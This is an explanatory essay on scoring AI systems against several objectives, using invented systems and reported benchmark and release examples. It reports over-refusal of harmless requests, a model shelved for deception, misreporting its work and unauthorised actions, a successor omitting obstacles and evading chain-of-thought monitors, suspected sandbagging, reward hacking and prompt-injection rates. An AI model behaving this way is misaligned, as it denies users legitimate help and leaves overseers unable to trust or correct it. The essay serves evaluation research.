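# Evaluating AI systems with several goals: objective by objective or as a whole

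## What it means to score a system that has several goals

People who build, buy or regulate AI systems usually want several things from them. A chatbot or a coding agent should refuse to help with a cyberattack, help with nearly everything else, and do so at a price someone will pay. Evaluators test these goals separately, and a change that improves one result often worsens another.

Suppose a developer releases a new version of a model. It refuses 98% of harmful requests, up from 90%, but answers 70% of harmless requests, down from 90%. A typical task costs 20 cents, down from 40. Is the new version better?

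Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of Claude Sonnet 5, includes a real case of this kind. On test cases about cyber misuse of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic called the results "more mixed", which is fair but leaves open whether the change was worth it.

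### Objectives, metrics and five example systems

An *objective* is a goal that people want the system to serve, such as safety, helpfulness or low cost. A *metric* is the measurement that stands in for an objective, such as the percentage of harmful requests that the system refuses.

The gap between the two can be wide. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, ran 21 freely downloadable language models through four sets of test prompts. One thing they measured was *over-refusal*, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, refused 11.12% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, a test whose prompts sound dangerous and are not. On XSTest, which pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure, the figure was 4.22%, and on BOLD, a set of mostly ordinary prompts drawn from Wikipedia, it was 2.80%.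 So one model has at least three over-refusal rates, and anyone who quotes a single one has already made a choice. (Most of the 21 models date from 2024 or earlier and are weak by current standards. Their numbers serve here to show how such comparisons work.)

*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) also points out that tests of this kind mostly look at each prompt by itself, so they measure how often a model refuses harmless requests but not whether a small rewording would turn an answer into a refusal. Two systems could each answer 90% of harmless requests even if one behaves predictably and the other's refusals depend on how the user phrases the question.

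The five invented systems below are the running example. Safety is the percentage of harmful requests refused, helpfulness is the percentage of harmless requests answered, and cost is in dollars per task. System B is the old version from the opening question, and system A is the new one.

| System | Safety (%) | Helpfulness (%) | Cost ($ per task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 70 | 0.20 |
| B | 90 | 90 | 0.40 |
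| C | 80 | 97 | 0.40 |
| D | 88 | 85 | 0.50 |
| E | 93 | 77 | 0.40 |

Each row is a *score vector*, a list of a system's separate scores for each objective. Score vectors are also used in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards which actions to take. In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert describe agents that keep such a list for every action they could take. A reader objected that an agent that then combines the scores using a fixed formula is a single-objective agent with a complicated objective. The reader still saw value in keeping the list, because people can inspect it and can change the formula later.

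### What the table settles by itself

One system *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates D because it refuses 90% of harmful requests against 88%, answers 90% of harmless ones against 85%, and costs ten cents less. Nobody who cares only about these three objectives has a reason to pick D, however they weight them.

None of the other four systems dominates another. Their safety ranking is A, E, B, C, and their helpfulness ranking is the reverse, so in any pair the safer system is less helpful. Differences in cost can't change this, because a system must be at least as good on every objective to dominate another.

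The *Pareto frontier* is the set of systems or settings that no available alternative dominates. Here it consists of A, B, C and E. The frontier depends on which alternatives are available, so a new system that scored 91, 91 and 0.35 would push B off it even though B had not changed.

The *exchange rate* between two objectives is how much of one a system loses for each unit gained in the other as it moves along the frontier from its current setting. B, C and E cost the same, so the table gives rough exchange rates between safety and helpfulness. Going from C to B gains ten points of safety and loses seven of helpfulness, or 0.7 points lost per point gained. Going from B to E gains three points of safety and loses thirteen of helpfulness, or more than four per point. Strictly, an exchange rate describes small adjustments to one system, such as tightening B's filter, so these ratios between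 separate systems are only approximations.

Choosing among A, B, C and E requires information that the table does not contain. One option is an *aggregate score*, a single number computed from the score vector by a stated rule. A *weight* is the importance that the aggregate gives to one objective. For example, *SLIM* (2026), a paper about merging several trained models into one, averages the percentage of harmful prompts refused and the percentage of harmless prompts not refused, giving each a weight of one half. Changing the weights can change how methods rank. On the Llama models tested in the same paper, its method ranked first of 11 in an average over five domains. It fell to third when the researchers dropped safety from the average, which is equivalent to giving safety a weight of zero.

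Some rules have weights that are harder to see. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) combines refusals of harmful and harmless requests into an F1 score, a standard formula from classification. F1 depends partly on what share of all refusals were of harmful requests, which changes with the mix of prompts in the test. Whoever assembled the test therefore set part of the weighting, perhaps without intending to. A rule that includes cost also has to put dollars and percentage points on one scale, a calibration problem that Smith and colleagues list as unsolved in their field.

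Another option is a *threshold*, a minimum score on one objective that a system must meet however well it does on the others. If a hospital requires 85% safety, C is ruled out despite its 97% helpfulness.

### What lies beneath the totals

The scores in the table are averages over many tasks. A *slice* is a subset of tasks examined on its own, such as medical questions or coding jobs, and its score can be very different from the average. On ToxiGen, a test built around hateful statements about social groups, Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of harmless prompts overall, but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people.

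*Effort* means the resources a system uses on a task: time, money, calls to outside tools, or tokens (the small chunks of text that a language model reads and writes). A *concession* is the amount of one objective given up for another. Developers sometimes announce concessions. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic explained that it had chosen a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyber tasks. As a result, its classifiers, the programs that screen requests, would keep blocking some benign or borderline uses.

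*Allocation* is how a system spreads its effort and concessions over slices and objectives. Suppose half of B's tasks are coding jobs and half are medical questions. B could spend 40 cents on each task, or 70 cents on every coding job and 10 cents on every medical question. It could answer 90% of the harmless requests in both slices, or 99% in coding and 81% in medicine. These versions of B all have the same score vector, but a patient or a programmer would rate them differently.

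### Wasteful, unbalanced or unacceptable

People who say a system makes bad trade-offs may mean any of three things. The system is wasteful if it could do better on one objective without doing worse on the others. It is unbalanced if it does less for some objective than it should. It is unacceptable if it fails to meet a required minimum. Each fault requires different evidence, and a system can have one without the others.

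Waste is the easiest to handle, because finding it takes only a score vector and a better alternative. D is wasteful because B is a better alternative. For a real example, *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) compares two ways of training a model to resist harmful requests, LPA and LAT, and tests both on 1,000 harmless prompts that widely used models tend to refuse. The two methods had matching scores on a standard safety test, but the model trained with LAT refused almost every harmless prompt, while the one trained with LPA refused at a rate close to the untreated model's. LAT's extra refusals therefore brought no benefit on these two metrics.

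Al Hasan and Biswas found a similar pattern across whole models. On OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B, a model of about the same size from Alibaba, did better on both measures, with rates of 0.80% and 0.16%. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.70% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of harmful ones. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was practically zero (−0.032), so models that refused more harmless prompts were not noticeably better at resisting misuse.

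Claims of dominance can be fragile, though. Qwen's lead over Llama on harmful prompts is only 0.14 percentage points, and the two AI judges that graded the answers often disagreed about which were unsafe. A different grader might reverse that lead, and Qwen would then no longer dominate Llama. Even so, Llama's extra ten points of over-refusal would still look like a poor trade-off.

Waste is hard to establish in a commercial product, as two recent Claude models show. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) listed Fable 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced prices of $8 and $40 for the next version and promised output up to 30% faster. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less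 sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic also counted about 55% fewer blocked requests in early testing and described the safeguards as equally robust. These changes appear to lower cost and increase helpfulness without reducing safety.

But a count of blocks includes both harmful and harmless requests, so fewer blocks mean more helpfulness only to the extent that the requests now let through were harmless. The claim of equal robustness is also the company's own. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi noticed some lower scores on the harmlessness tests in the new system card, but suspected that the model was often right and the grading wrong. A claim of dominance fails if even one score is lower. And even if Fable 5.2 does dominate Fable 5.1, that does not make Fable 5.1 wasteful in September, when nobody could yet choose its successor.

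Imbalance is harder to show, because someone has to decide how much weight each objective deserves. LPA avoids the near-total refusal of LAT, but it still raised over-refusal 13 points above the untreated model's 53%, which the researchers count as a real drawback. Whether the added safety justified that increase is a question of balance. The same question arises for Falcon-3-7B in the study by Al Hasan and Biswas. On OR-Bench, Falcon gave no unsafe answers to harmful prompts and refused 9.47% of harmless ones, while Qwen gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of harmful prompts and refused 0.80% of harmless ones. Falcon is on the frontier, but its users lose more than eight points of helpfulness for less than a fifth of a point of safety. That trade is reasonable if the rare failure would be a catastrophe, but not if it would be a rude joke.

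*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) reports the same tension among add-on defences for language models. The most conservative defences often refused safe prompts, while Self-Paraphrase refused the fewest safe prompts but was less effective at blocking unsafe ones. These results alone are not enough to determine which defence has the right balance.

The right balance may also differ between customers, and some sellers leave part of the choice to them. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, with strict cyber and biology safeguards for the general public (Fable) and looser ones for organisations it has vetted (Mythos). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* presents two models as different balances of capability and cost.

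A system is acceptable if it meets every minimum the buyer sets, whether or not it has either of the other two faults. Suppose a buyer requires at least 85% safety and 75% helpfulness. A fails on helpfulness and C fails on safety, though both are on the frontier. D meets both minimums, though B scores higher on every goal. A buyer who checks only the minimums may therefore choose D, and one who checks only for waste may choose C. If the buyer raises the safety minimum to 99%, even the best of the five systems is unacceptable.

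Neither version dominates the other, so comparing them doesn't show that either is wasteful. If the buyer requires 75% helpfulness, the new version is unacceptable. Without such a minimum, the dispute is over whether gaining eight points of safety and saving twenty cents a task is worth losing twenty points of helpfulness.

### Four views

There are four main ways to evaluate an AI system that has several goals. Some evaluators give each objective its own test and pass mark, and consider a system good enough when it passes them all. Others combine the objectives into one score. They argue that choosing between systems already implies some weighting of the objectives, so evaluators should state the rule and compare the resulting numbers. A third group compares whole ranges of trade-offs, because a developer can usually adjust a system to many settings and a single set of scores describes only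 one of them. A common tool for this is hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible scores a system's range of trade-offs covers. A fourth group examines which tasks get the effort and which users are made worse off by the trade-offs, because two systems with identical totals can differ in both.

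## Judging each objective against its own standard

If a hospital choosing a chatbot averaged each system's safety and helpfulness scores, C in the running example would get 88.5 and E would get 85. C would look better, even though it complies with 20% of harmful requests and E with 7%. If some of those requests are for ways to poison a patient, the hospital may decide that no amount of help with appointment letters makes up for the difference.

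The main reason for giving each objective its own standard is that success on one goal shouldn't make up for certain failures on another. This reason is especially persuasive when different people get the benefits and the harms, as when a clerk saves an hour on letters but a patient gets poisoned.

Separate scores also show developers what to fix. When OpenAI tested its GPT-6.2 models, released in November 2026, it found that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its rules. OpenAI then adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse, and thezvi judged in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that this partly fixed the problem. The models had also improved at professional work, so a combined score might have risen and hidden the decline.

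Finally, nobody has to agree on weights. The hospital's lawyer can set a minimum for safety and its head nurse a minimum for helpfulness, without negotiating how many points of one are worth a point of the other. But if the lawyer demands 95% safety and the nurse 80% helpfulness, none of the five systems qualifies, and either the lawyer or the nurse has to accept a lower minimum or the hospital buys nothing.

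### Minimums, constraints and strict priorities

The simplest rule is to accept any system that meets every threshold. With thresholds of 90 for safety and 80 for helpfulness, A and E fail on helpfulness, C and D fail on safety, and only B passes. With lower thresholds, several systems may pass, and the rule gives the buyer no way to choose among them.

*Constrained optimisation* adds a way to choose between systems. The buyer picks one objective to maximise and sets minimums on the others, for example "the most helpful system with at least 90% safety". The table below shows which system to choose for every possible safety minimum.

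| Safety minimum (%) | Most helpful system that meets it | Its helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 or less | C | 97 |
| Above 80, up to 90 | B | 90 |
| Above 90, up to 93 | E | 77 |
| Above 93, up to 98 | A | 70 |
| Above 98 | None | – |

*Lexicographic ordering* is stricter. As in alphabetical order, the buyer compares systems on the most important objective and looks at the next one only to break a tie. If safety comes first, the ranking is A, E, B, D, C, whatever the other columns contain. But exact ties are rare, so the second objective hardly ever matters. A useless program that refused every request would score 100% on safety and rank above all five systems.

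A common fix combines the two ideas. The buyer treats every system with at least 90% safety as tied on safety and ranks those by helpfulness, which gives B, E, A. Systems below the minimum come next in order of safety, D and then C. If any system meets the minimum, the winner is the same as under constrained optimisation. If only C and D were on sale, the buyer would take neither under constrained optimisation but would take D under the combined ordering. Which is better depends on whether the buyer can do without a system.

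### How evaluators and developers use separate standards

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of leading models on 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists manipulative design, ideological bias and excessive use of tokens among the subjects. Gray Swan reports results separately for each hazard, and a developer's standing can change completely from one hazard to the next.

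Reward hacking is when a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without really doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 followed at 4.1%, while xAI's Grok 4.7 was at 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. Google did best on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon. The rates were highest for two models with downloadable weights, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL at 94.3% and, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64.7%.

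Google's two extreme results come from different models, so they don't show that one model is excellent on one hazard and terrible on another. But no Google model placed higher than eighth on reward hacking, where OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. Averaging Flash's 62.8% with Argon's 2.3% would give Google a hazard score of about 33%, which describes neither model and wouldn't help customers. They need separate figures, because prompt injection matters more to a company whose agent reads emails from strangers, and reward hacking matters more to one whose agent works until its own tests pass.

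Gray Swan publishes rates, so each customer still has to decide how high a rate is too high. OpenAI goes further by assigning each model a level in each of several risk categories under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. The levels measure dangerous capability, so a higher level calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity. That means the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

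A low level in one category doesn't cancel a high level in another. OpenAI treated its GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, though none reached High in AI self-improvement. The later GPT-6.2 Sol was Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra differed only in self-improvement, where it was the first of OpenAI's released models to reach High. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section and separate tests for each category.

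Even when the assessment is split up this way, individual parts can be hard. In biology, OpenAI's own tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi suspected that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. If he is right, the model could look less dangerous than it is and get a lower level than it should.

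### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

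The model had improved in other ways. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes progress on "model laziness", the tendency to put in less effort when a task gets hard, and a conflict between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unauthorised actions. The model gained on one objective and lost on another, and OpenAI held back the release despite the gain. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reported its work.

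Separate scores also helped with the repair, because a low overall score would have given the engineers much less information about what to fix. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI planned to keep the base model, look for the cause of the two failures and use further training to reward the right behaviour.

OpenAI may have made this decision because it uses firm minimums, but a company that weighed everything together, and gave scope and honesty a lot of weight, could have made the same one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) supports the first explanation, since the company requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage and holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. But Jain also said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off", which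 fits the second.

The next release makes the question harder. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, nearly two months after the cancellation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In passages of the system card quoted by thezvi, OpenAI reported that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers).

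The first of these weaknesses is close to one of the reasons for holding back GPT-6.1, though leaving out an obstacle isn't quite the same as misreporting an action. OpenAI clearly doesn't require every new model to match its predecessor on every safety test. It also released GPT-6 Astra in September despite finding that monitors could catch its misbehaviour less reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The minimum for honest reporting may be low enough to allow a small decline, or OpenAI may have counted other improvements in the model's favour. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a gain of 5.2 points over GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Outsiders could tell whether the minimum was fixed or flexible only if OpenAI stated it before running the tests.

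### The implied price of a minimum

The main objection to separate standards is that a threshold implicitly weights the objectives against each other. Someone who requires 90% safety but not 91% has decided that the extra point isn't worth what would be lost on other objectives. On this view, people who set minimums still trade one objective against another, but without examining how much of one they give up for the other.

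A little calculus makes the objection precise. Suppose B's developer can adjust its safety filter freely. Write s for the percentage of harmful requests the system refuses, and suppose that for s between 80 and 100 the best achievable helpfulness is

H(s) = 100 − (s − 80)² / 10.

The curve is invented, but it passes through B's actual scores: at 90% safety it gives 90% helpfulness. More safety always costs some helpfulness in this range, so a developer facing a minimum t will set s exactly equal to t. If someone raises the minimum slightly, the best achievable helpfulness changes at the rate

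H′(t) = −(t − 80) / 5,

which is −2 when t is 90. One more point of required safety costs about two points of helpfulness. At a minimum of 95, the price has risen to three.

The *Lagrange multiplier* is the standard way to find this price when there are many dials instead of one. Replace the fixed minimum with a reward of λ (lambda) for every point of safety above t and an equal penalty for every point below it. The developer now maximises

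H(s) + λ(s − t).

At the best setting the slope of this expression is zero, so H′(s) + λ = 0 and λ = −H′(s). The best setting is 90 when λ is 2. A developer with a firm minimum of 90 therefore chooses the same filter as a developer with no minimum who values a point of safety at two points of helpfulness. The multiplier λ is both the exchange rate between safety and helpfulness at that setting and the helpfulness lost by raising the minimum one point. If the minimum were only 75, the developer would choose 80 anyway, since helpfulness peaks there. The minimum would then not reduce helpfulness, and λ would be zero.

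When there are only a few systems to choose from, helpfulness drops in steps as the safety minimum rises. In the table above, raising the minimum from 81 to 90 doesn't reduce helpfulness, because the buyer chooses B throughout. Raising it from 90 to 91 reduces helpfulness by 13 points, because the buyer has to switch to E. A committee deciding between 90 and 91 would probably want to know that.

*Safe RLHF*, a 2023 paper by Dai and colleagues, uses a multiplier in training. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. The researchers had people compare answers separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and trained a separate model to predict each kind of judgement. They then trained a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average predicted harm below a limit.

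The training program raised λ when average harm was above the limit, so that harm counted for more in the next update, and lowered it when harm was below the limit. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the researchers' test prompts fell from about 53% to about 2.5%. The starting model, Alpaca-7B, is long obsolete, and developers have since tried other approaches, such as safe-completion training, which rewards a safe partial answer over a flat refusal. The objection is still right that the program used a weight at every step of training, but nobody chose that weight directly, because it followed from the limit the researchers had set.

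The limit in *Safe RLHF* also applied only to the average harm score. Suppose the limit is zero and four answers have harm scores of 8, −3, −3 and −3. The average is −0.25, so the model passes, even though one answer was very harmful. A minimum on one objective stops gains on other objectives from making up for a shortfall, but mild cases within that objective can still make up for severe ones. Preventing that requires further minimums for particular subsets of cases or for the worst single answers.

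### Just below and far above the line

System D fails the safety minimum of 90 by two points. C fails by ten, and under a pass mark both get the same verdict. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, B would comply with 100, D with 120 and C with 200. It seems odd to accept B and reject D because of 20 requests, and then to treat D no better than C. (In this case D is no loss, because B dominates it, but a threshold would treat D in the same way if it were the cheapest system on the market.)

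Measurement error makes the sharp cutoff worse. Suppose evaluators estimate safety from 1,000 randomly chosen harmful prompts. If B's true refusal rate is exactly 90%, it will score 90% or more only about half the time. D, with a true rate of 88%, would pass about 3% of the time. With 200 prompts, D would pass about 22% of the time, and a developer who could retake the test would soon pass. Evaluators can require a score clearly above the minimum, but B would then fail.

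The same caution applies to small gaps in the Frontier Hazard Tracker. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are 3.3 percentage points apart on reward hacking, less than the 4 points that one scenario in 25 is worth. A pass mark of 3% would pass one and fail the other on very little evidence. This caution doesn't apply to the much larger gap between either of them and Grok 4.7, at 50.9%.

Systems also get no credit for exceeding the minimum. Suppose system A refuses 98% of harmful requests and system B refuses 90%, so B lets through five times as many. If the rule is to maximise helpfulness subject to 90% safety, this difference doesn't affect their ranking. A developer who follows the rule will stop improving safety at 90%, and may lower it from a higher level to gain helpfulness, as the filter example shows.

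Publishing the actual scores next to the pass mark helps with this. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety, but a list of passes and failures would give developers who already pass little reason to improve. Using several levels, as OpenAI does, also replaces one large jump at the pass mark with a few smaller ones. Subtracting points in proportion to any shortfall removes the jump altogether, but someone then has to weight the objective by deciding how many points to subtract.

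### Whether a minimum needs an exchange rate

Defenders of minimums can accept the calculus and still deny that it undermines minimums. They can reply that the multiplier is a consequence of the minimum and needn't be the reason for it.

Suppose the hospital's chatbot gets 1,000 harmful requests a day, and its staff can catch and handle 100 bad answers a day before they do damage. The chatbot must then refuse at least 90% of those requests. The staff's capacity determines this minimum, so the hospital doesn't have to decide how much helpfulness a point of safety is worth. A minimum can also come from a law, a promise to customers or the performance of the system already in use.

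A minimum and a weight that agree on one curve can also lead to different choices when the curve changes. Suppose a new technique halves the helpfulness lost at each level of safety, so that the curve becomes H(s) = 100 − (s − 80)² / 20. The developer with a minimum of 90 stays at 90% safety and takes the whole benefit as helpfulness, which rises to 95%. The developer who values a point of safety at two points of helpfulness moves to 100% safety and accepts 80% helpfulness. If the loss doubles instead, the first developer stays at 90% safety and helpfulness drops to 80%. The second lowers safety to 85%, and the hospital's staff would face 150 bad answers a day when they can handle only 100.

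Even among the five fixed systems, a minimum can lead to a choice that no fixed weight would produce. A buyer who requires 92% safety and then maximises helpfulness picks E. On a weighted sum of safety and helpfulness, E beats B only if a point of safety is worth more than 4.3 points of helpfulness, and beats A only if a point of safety is worth less than 1.4. No weight meets both conditions, and counting cost doesn't help, since E costs as much as B and twice as much as A. An advocate of weights would call this a good reason not to buy E.

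The objection is still partly right. The hospital could hire more staff, so the limit of 100 bad answers a day is partly a decision about money. Many minimums are also round numbers with no argument behind them, and for those the implied trade-off may be the only check available. If someone has set the safety minimum at 91 and learns that lowering it to 90 would add 13 points of helpfulness, they should be able to explain what goes wrong at 90. The hospital could explain why the minimum shouldn't be below 90, because its staff would be overwhelmed, but it couldn't explain why the minimum should be 91 instead of 90.

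## Combining the objectives into one score

People who favour a combined score start from the fact that someone has to make a choice, and that choice will favour some objectives over others whether or not anyone has worked out by how much. For example, a hospital that can't explain why its safety minimum is 91 instead of 90 still has to buy one of the chatbots or go without.

The choices should also be consistent. Suppose the hospital's purchasing committee prefers A to B and B to C because the first is safer in each case, but prefers C to A because A refuses so many harmless requests. If it owned C, a supplier could charge it a small fee to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. The committee would have paid three fees and still have C. A committee that avoids such cycles and can compare any two systems can rank five systems and turn that ranking into scores.

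This doesn't yet show that the hospital should use weights. The buyer who required 92% safety and chose E was consistent, even though no weights on safety and helpfulness would have led to that choice.

A better reason to use weights is that other people can check them. If the committee announces that it gave safety a weight of 0.6, a patients' group can argue that 0.6 is too low and calculate how high the weight would have to be for the committee to buy a different system. If the committee says only that B seemed best overall, the group can't tell which part of the reasoning to dispute. A published rule also makes it harder for the committee to change its reasoning next year to favor a supplier it likes.

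### Four rules for combining scores

The main rules differ in how far a good score on one objective can make up for a bad score on another. Write S for safety, H for helpfulness and w for the weight on safety, a number between 0 and 1. The *weighted mean* is

wS + (1 − w)H.

In a weighted mean, a gain on one objective can fully offset a loss on the other, at a constant rate. With equal weights, an extra point of helpfulness cancels the loss of a point of safety, whether safety falls from 95 to 94 or from 5 to 4. A program that refuses every request scores 100 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, so its mean is 50. If safety's weight is 0.9, this program scores 90, the same as B.

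The *weighted geometric mean* is

S^w × H^(1 − w).

With equal weights, this is the square root of S × H. Doubling one score offsets halving the other, so a point added to the lower score counts for more. At A's scores of 98 and 70, an extra point of helpfulness offsets a loss of about 1.4 points of safety, while at C's scores it offsets only about 0.8. The program that refuses everything scores zero because a zero on either objective makes the product zero.

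The *minimum* is the lower of S and H, so a high score never makes up for a low one, and improving the higher score has no effect.

The choice between these rules can change a model's grade. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* presents an index that scores models from 0 to 100 on four dimensions, based partly on the EU's AI Act and human rights case law, and averages the scores with equal weights. In one edition, Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini scored 57.2, 96, 0 and 61. Its mean is 54, which EuroSafeAI grades as "Fair", but its geometric mean and minimum are both zero. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.3, 92, 2.24 and 80. Its mean of 61 is also "Fair", but its geometric mean of 33 would be "Poor". But Grok 4.1 Thinking and Mistral Large 3 also did badly on the third dimension, scoring below 2. If that test is just unusually harsh, it would determine most of the ranking under the geometric mean or the minimum.

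*Soft maximin* is a compromise between the mean and the minimum. (Maximin means making the lowest score as high as possible.) Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, put each objective through a curve before adding up the results. If x is the gain or loss on one objective compared with doing nothing, their most successful curve is

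f(x) = ln(x + 1) when x is above zero,

f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) when x is zero or below.

Each further unit of gain adds less than the one before, and each further unit of loss subtracts more. With two objectives, a gain of about 4.6 makes up for a loss of 1, but it takes a gain of almost 600 to make up for a loss of 2, and more than 190 million to make up for a loss of 3. Gains can therefore offset small losses but practically never large ones. A stricter curve in the paper caps the value of any gain at 1, so no gain on a single objective can make up for a loss of 0.7 or more on another. A looser curve adds a linear term, so a gain of 7.4 makes up for a loss of 2.

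Smith and colleagues prefer a smooth curve to a threshold because people may not know the right threshold in advance, and because a goal rarely stops mattering once it reaches a set level. They also argue that with dozens of objectives, the strict minimum would usually lead an agent to do nothing, because almost any action would make at least one objective slightly worse.

In 2021 they tested the curves in small simulated worlds. In one, an agent carries bottles along a corridor, sometimes drops them, and loses 50 points for each bottle it leaves behind. Agents trained with the curve above learned faster than agents trained with an established method that used thresholds. That is some evidence for using the curve to train simple agents, but we can't tell from it whether a hospital should use the curve to rank chatbots.

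The table applies all four rules to the running example, with equal weights. Soft maximin needs a zero point and a unit, so suppose that the hospital regards 85% as neutral on both objectives and counts ten percentage points as one unit.

| System | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | Soft maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.0 | 82.8 | 70 | −2.65 |
| B | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90 | 0.81 |
| C | 88.5 | 88.1 | 80 | 0.14 |
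| D | 86.5 | 86.5 | 85 | 0.26 |
| E | 85.0 | 84.6 | 77 | −0.64 |

B wins under every rule. C comes second under both means, but D comes second under the minimum and soft maximin because it has no score as low as C's 80% for safety. The soft maximin result depends on the choice of unit, which determines how soft the rule is. If the hospital counted 100 points as one unit, all the gains and losses would be small, the curve would be nearly straight, and C would move back ahead of D.

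### How the weights choose the winner

The weighted mean of each system depends on w as follows:

| System | Weighted mean of safety and helpfulness |
|---|---|
| A | 70 + 28w |
| B | 90 |
| C | 97 − 17w |
| D | 85 + 3w |
| E | 77 + 16w |

C beats B when 97 − 17w > 90, which means w is below 7/17 (about 0.41). A beats B when 70 + 28w > 90, which means w is above 20/28 (about 0.71). B wins between those values. D never scores above 88. E overtakes B only when w is above 0.81, where A is ahead of both.

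These limits can also be expressed as exchange rates. B is the best choice for a buyer who thinks a point of safety is worth more than 0.7 points of helpfulness (the rate between C and B) but less than 2.5 (the rate between B and A).

Two members of the committee could therefore disagree about safety's weight and still buy the same system. If one set it at 0.45 and the other at 0.70, both would pick B. They would have to settle their disagreement only if one of them went below 0.41 or above 0.71. This partly answers the complaint that nobody can agree on weights, since people often need to agree only on a range.

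With equal weights, B scores six points higher than A but costs 20 cents more per task. The hospital should buy A if it thinks saving that 20 cents is worth more than six points of the combined score. Most people don't know whether it is, which is a good reason to look for weights with a more natural meaning.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

On December 1, 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index, which combines safety and helpfulness with a weighted mean. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index draws on five evaluations. Four are versions of the public tests FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench (which Al Hasan and Biswas also used). The company developed the fifth to test whether models still refuse when an attacker uses common tricks.

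The index includes harmful and harmless requests about the same types of harm. For example, a harmful request might be for instructions on making a nerve agent, and a harmless one might be for information on how doctors treat someone exposed to it. A model therefore can't earn a high helpfulness score by answering questions on unrelated topics such as gardening, and it loses points if it refuses everything that sounds dangerous.

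Artificial Analysis combines the percentage of harmful requests a model refuses and the percentage of harmless requests it answers into one score. It counts the harmless requests because otherwise a model that refused everything would come first. It gives refusals of harmful requests more weight because of how serious the harms are.

The ranking can depend on how much more weight one objective gets. In the running example, any weight above 0.5 on safety favours refusal, but a weight of 0.6 ranks B first and a weight of 0.8 ranks A first. A reader who knows only that the score favours refusal can't tell whether A or B ranks first.

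Nvidia and Microsoft helped draw up the list of risks behind the index. The list has five broad areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias. For now, the index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Artificial Analysis left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the correct response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because it depends so much on context. It plans to add more of these areas later, and hopes that the uncontroversial harms will give the industry a baseline to build on.

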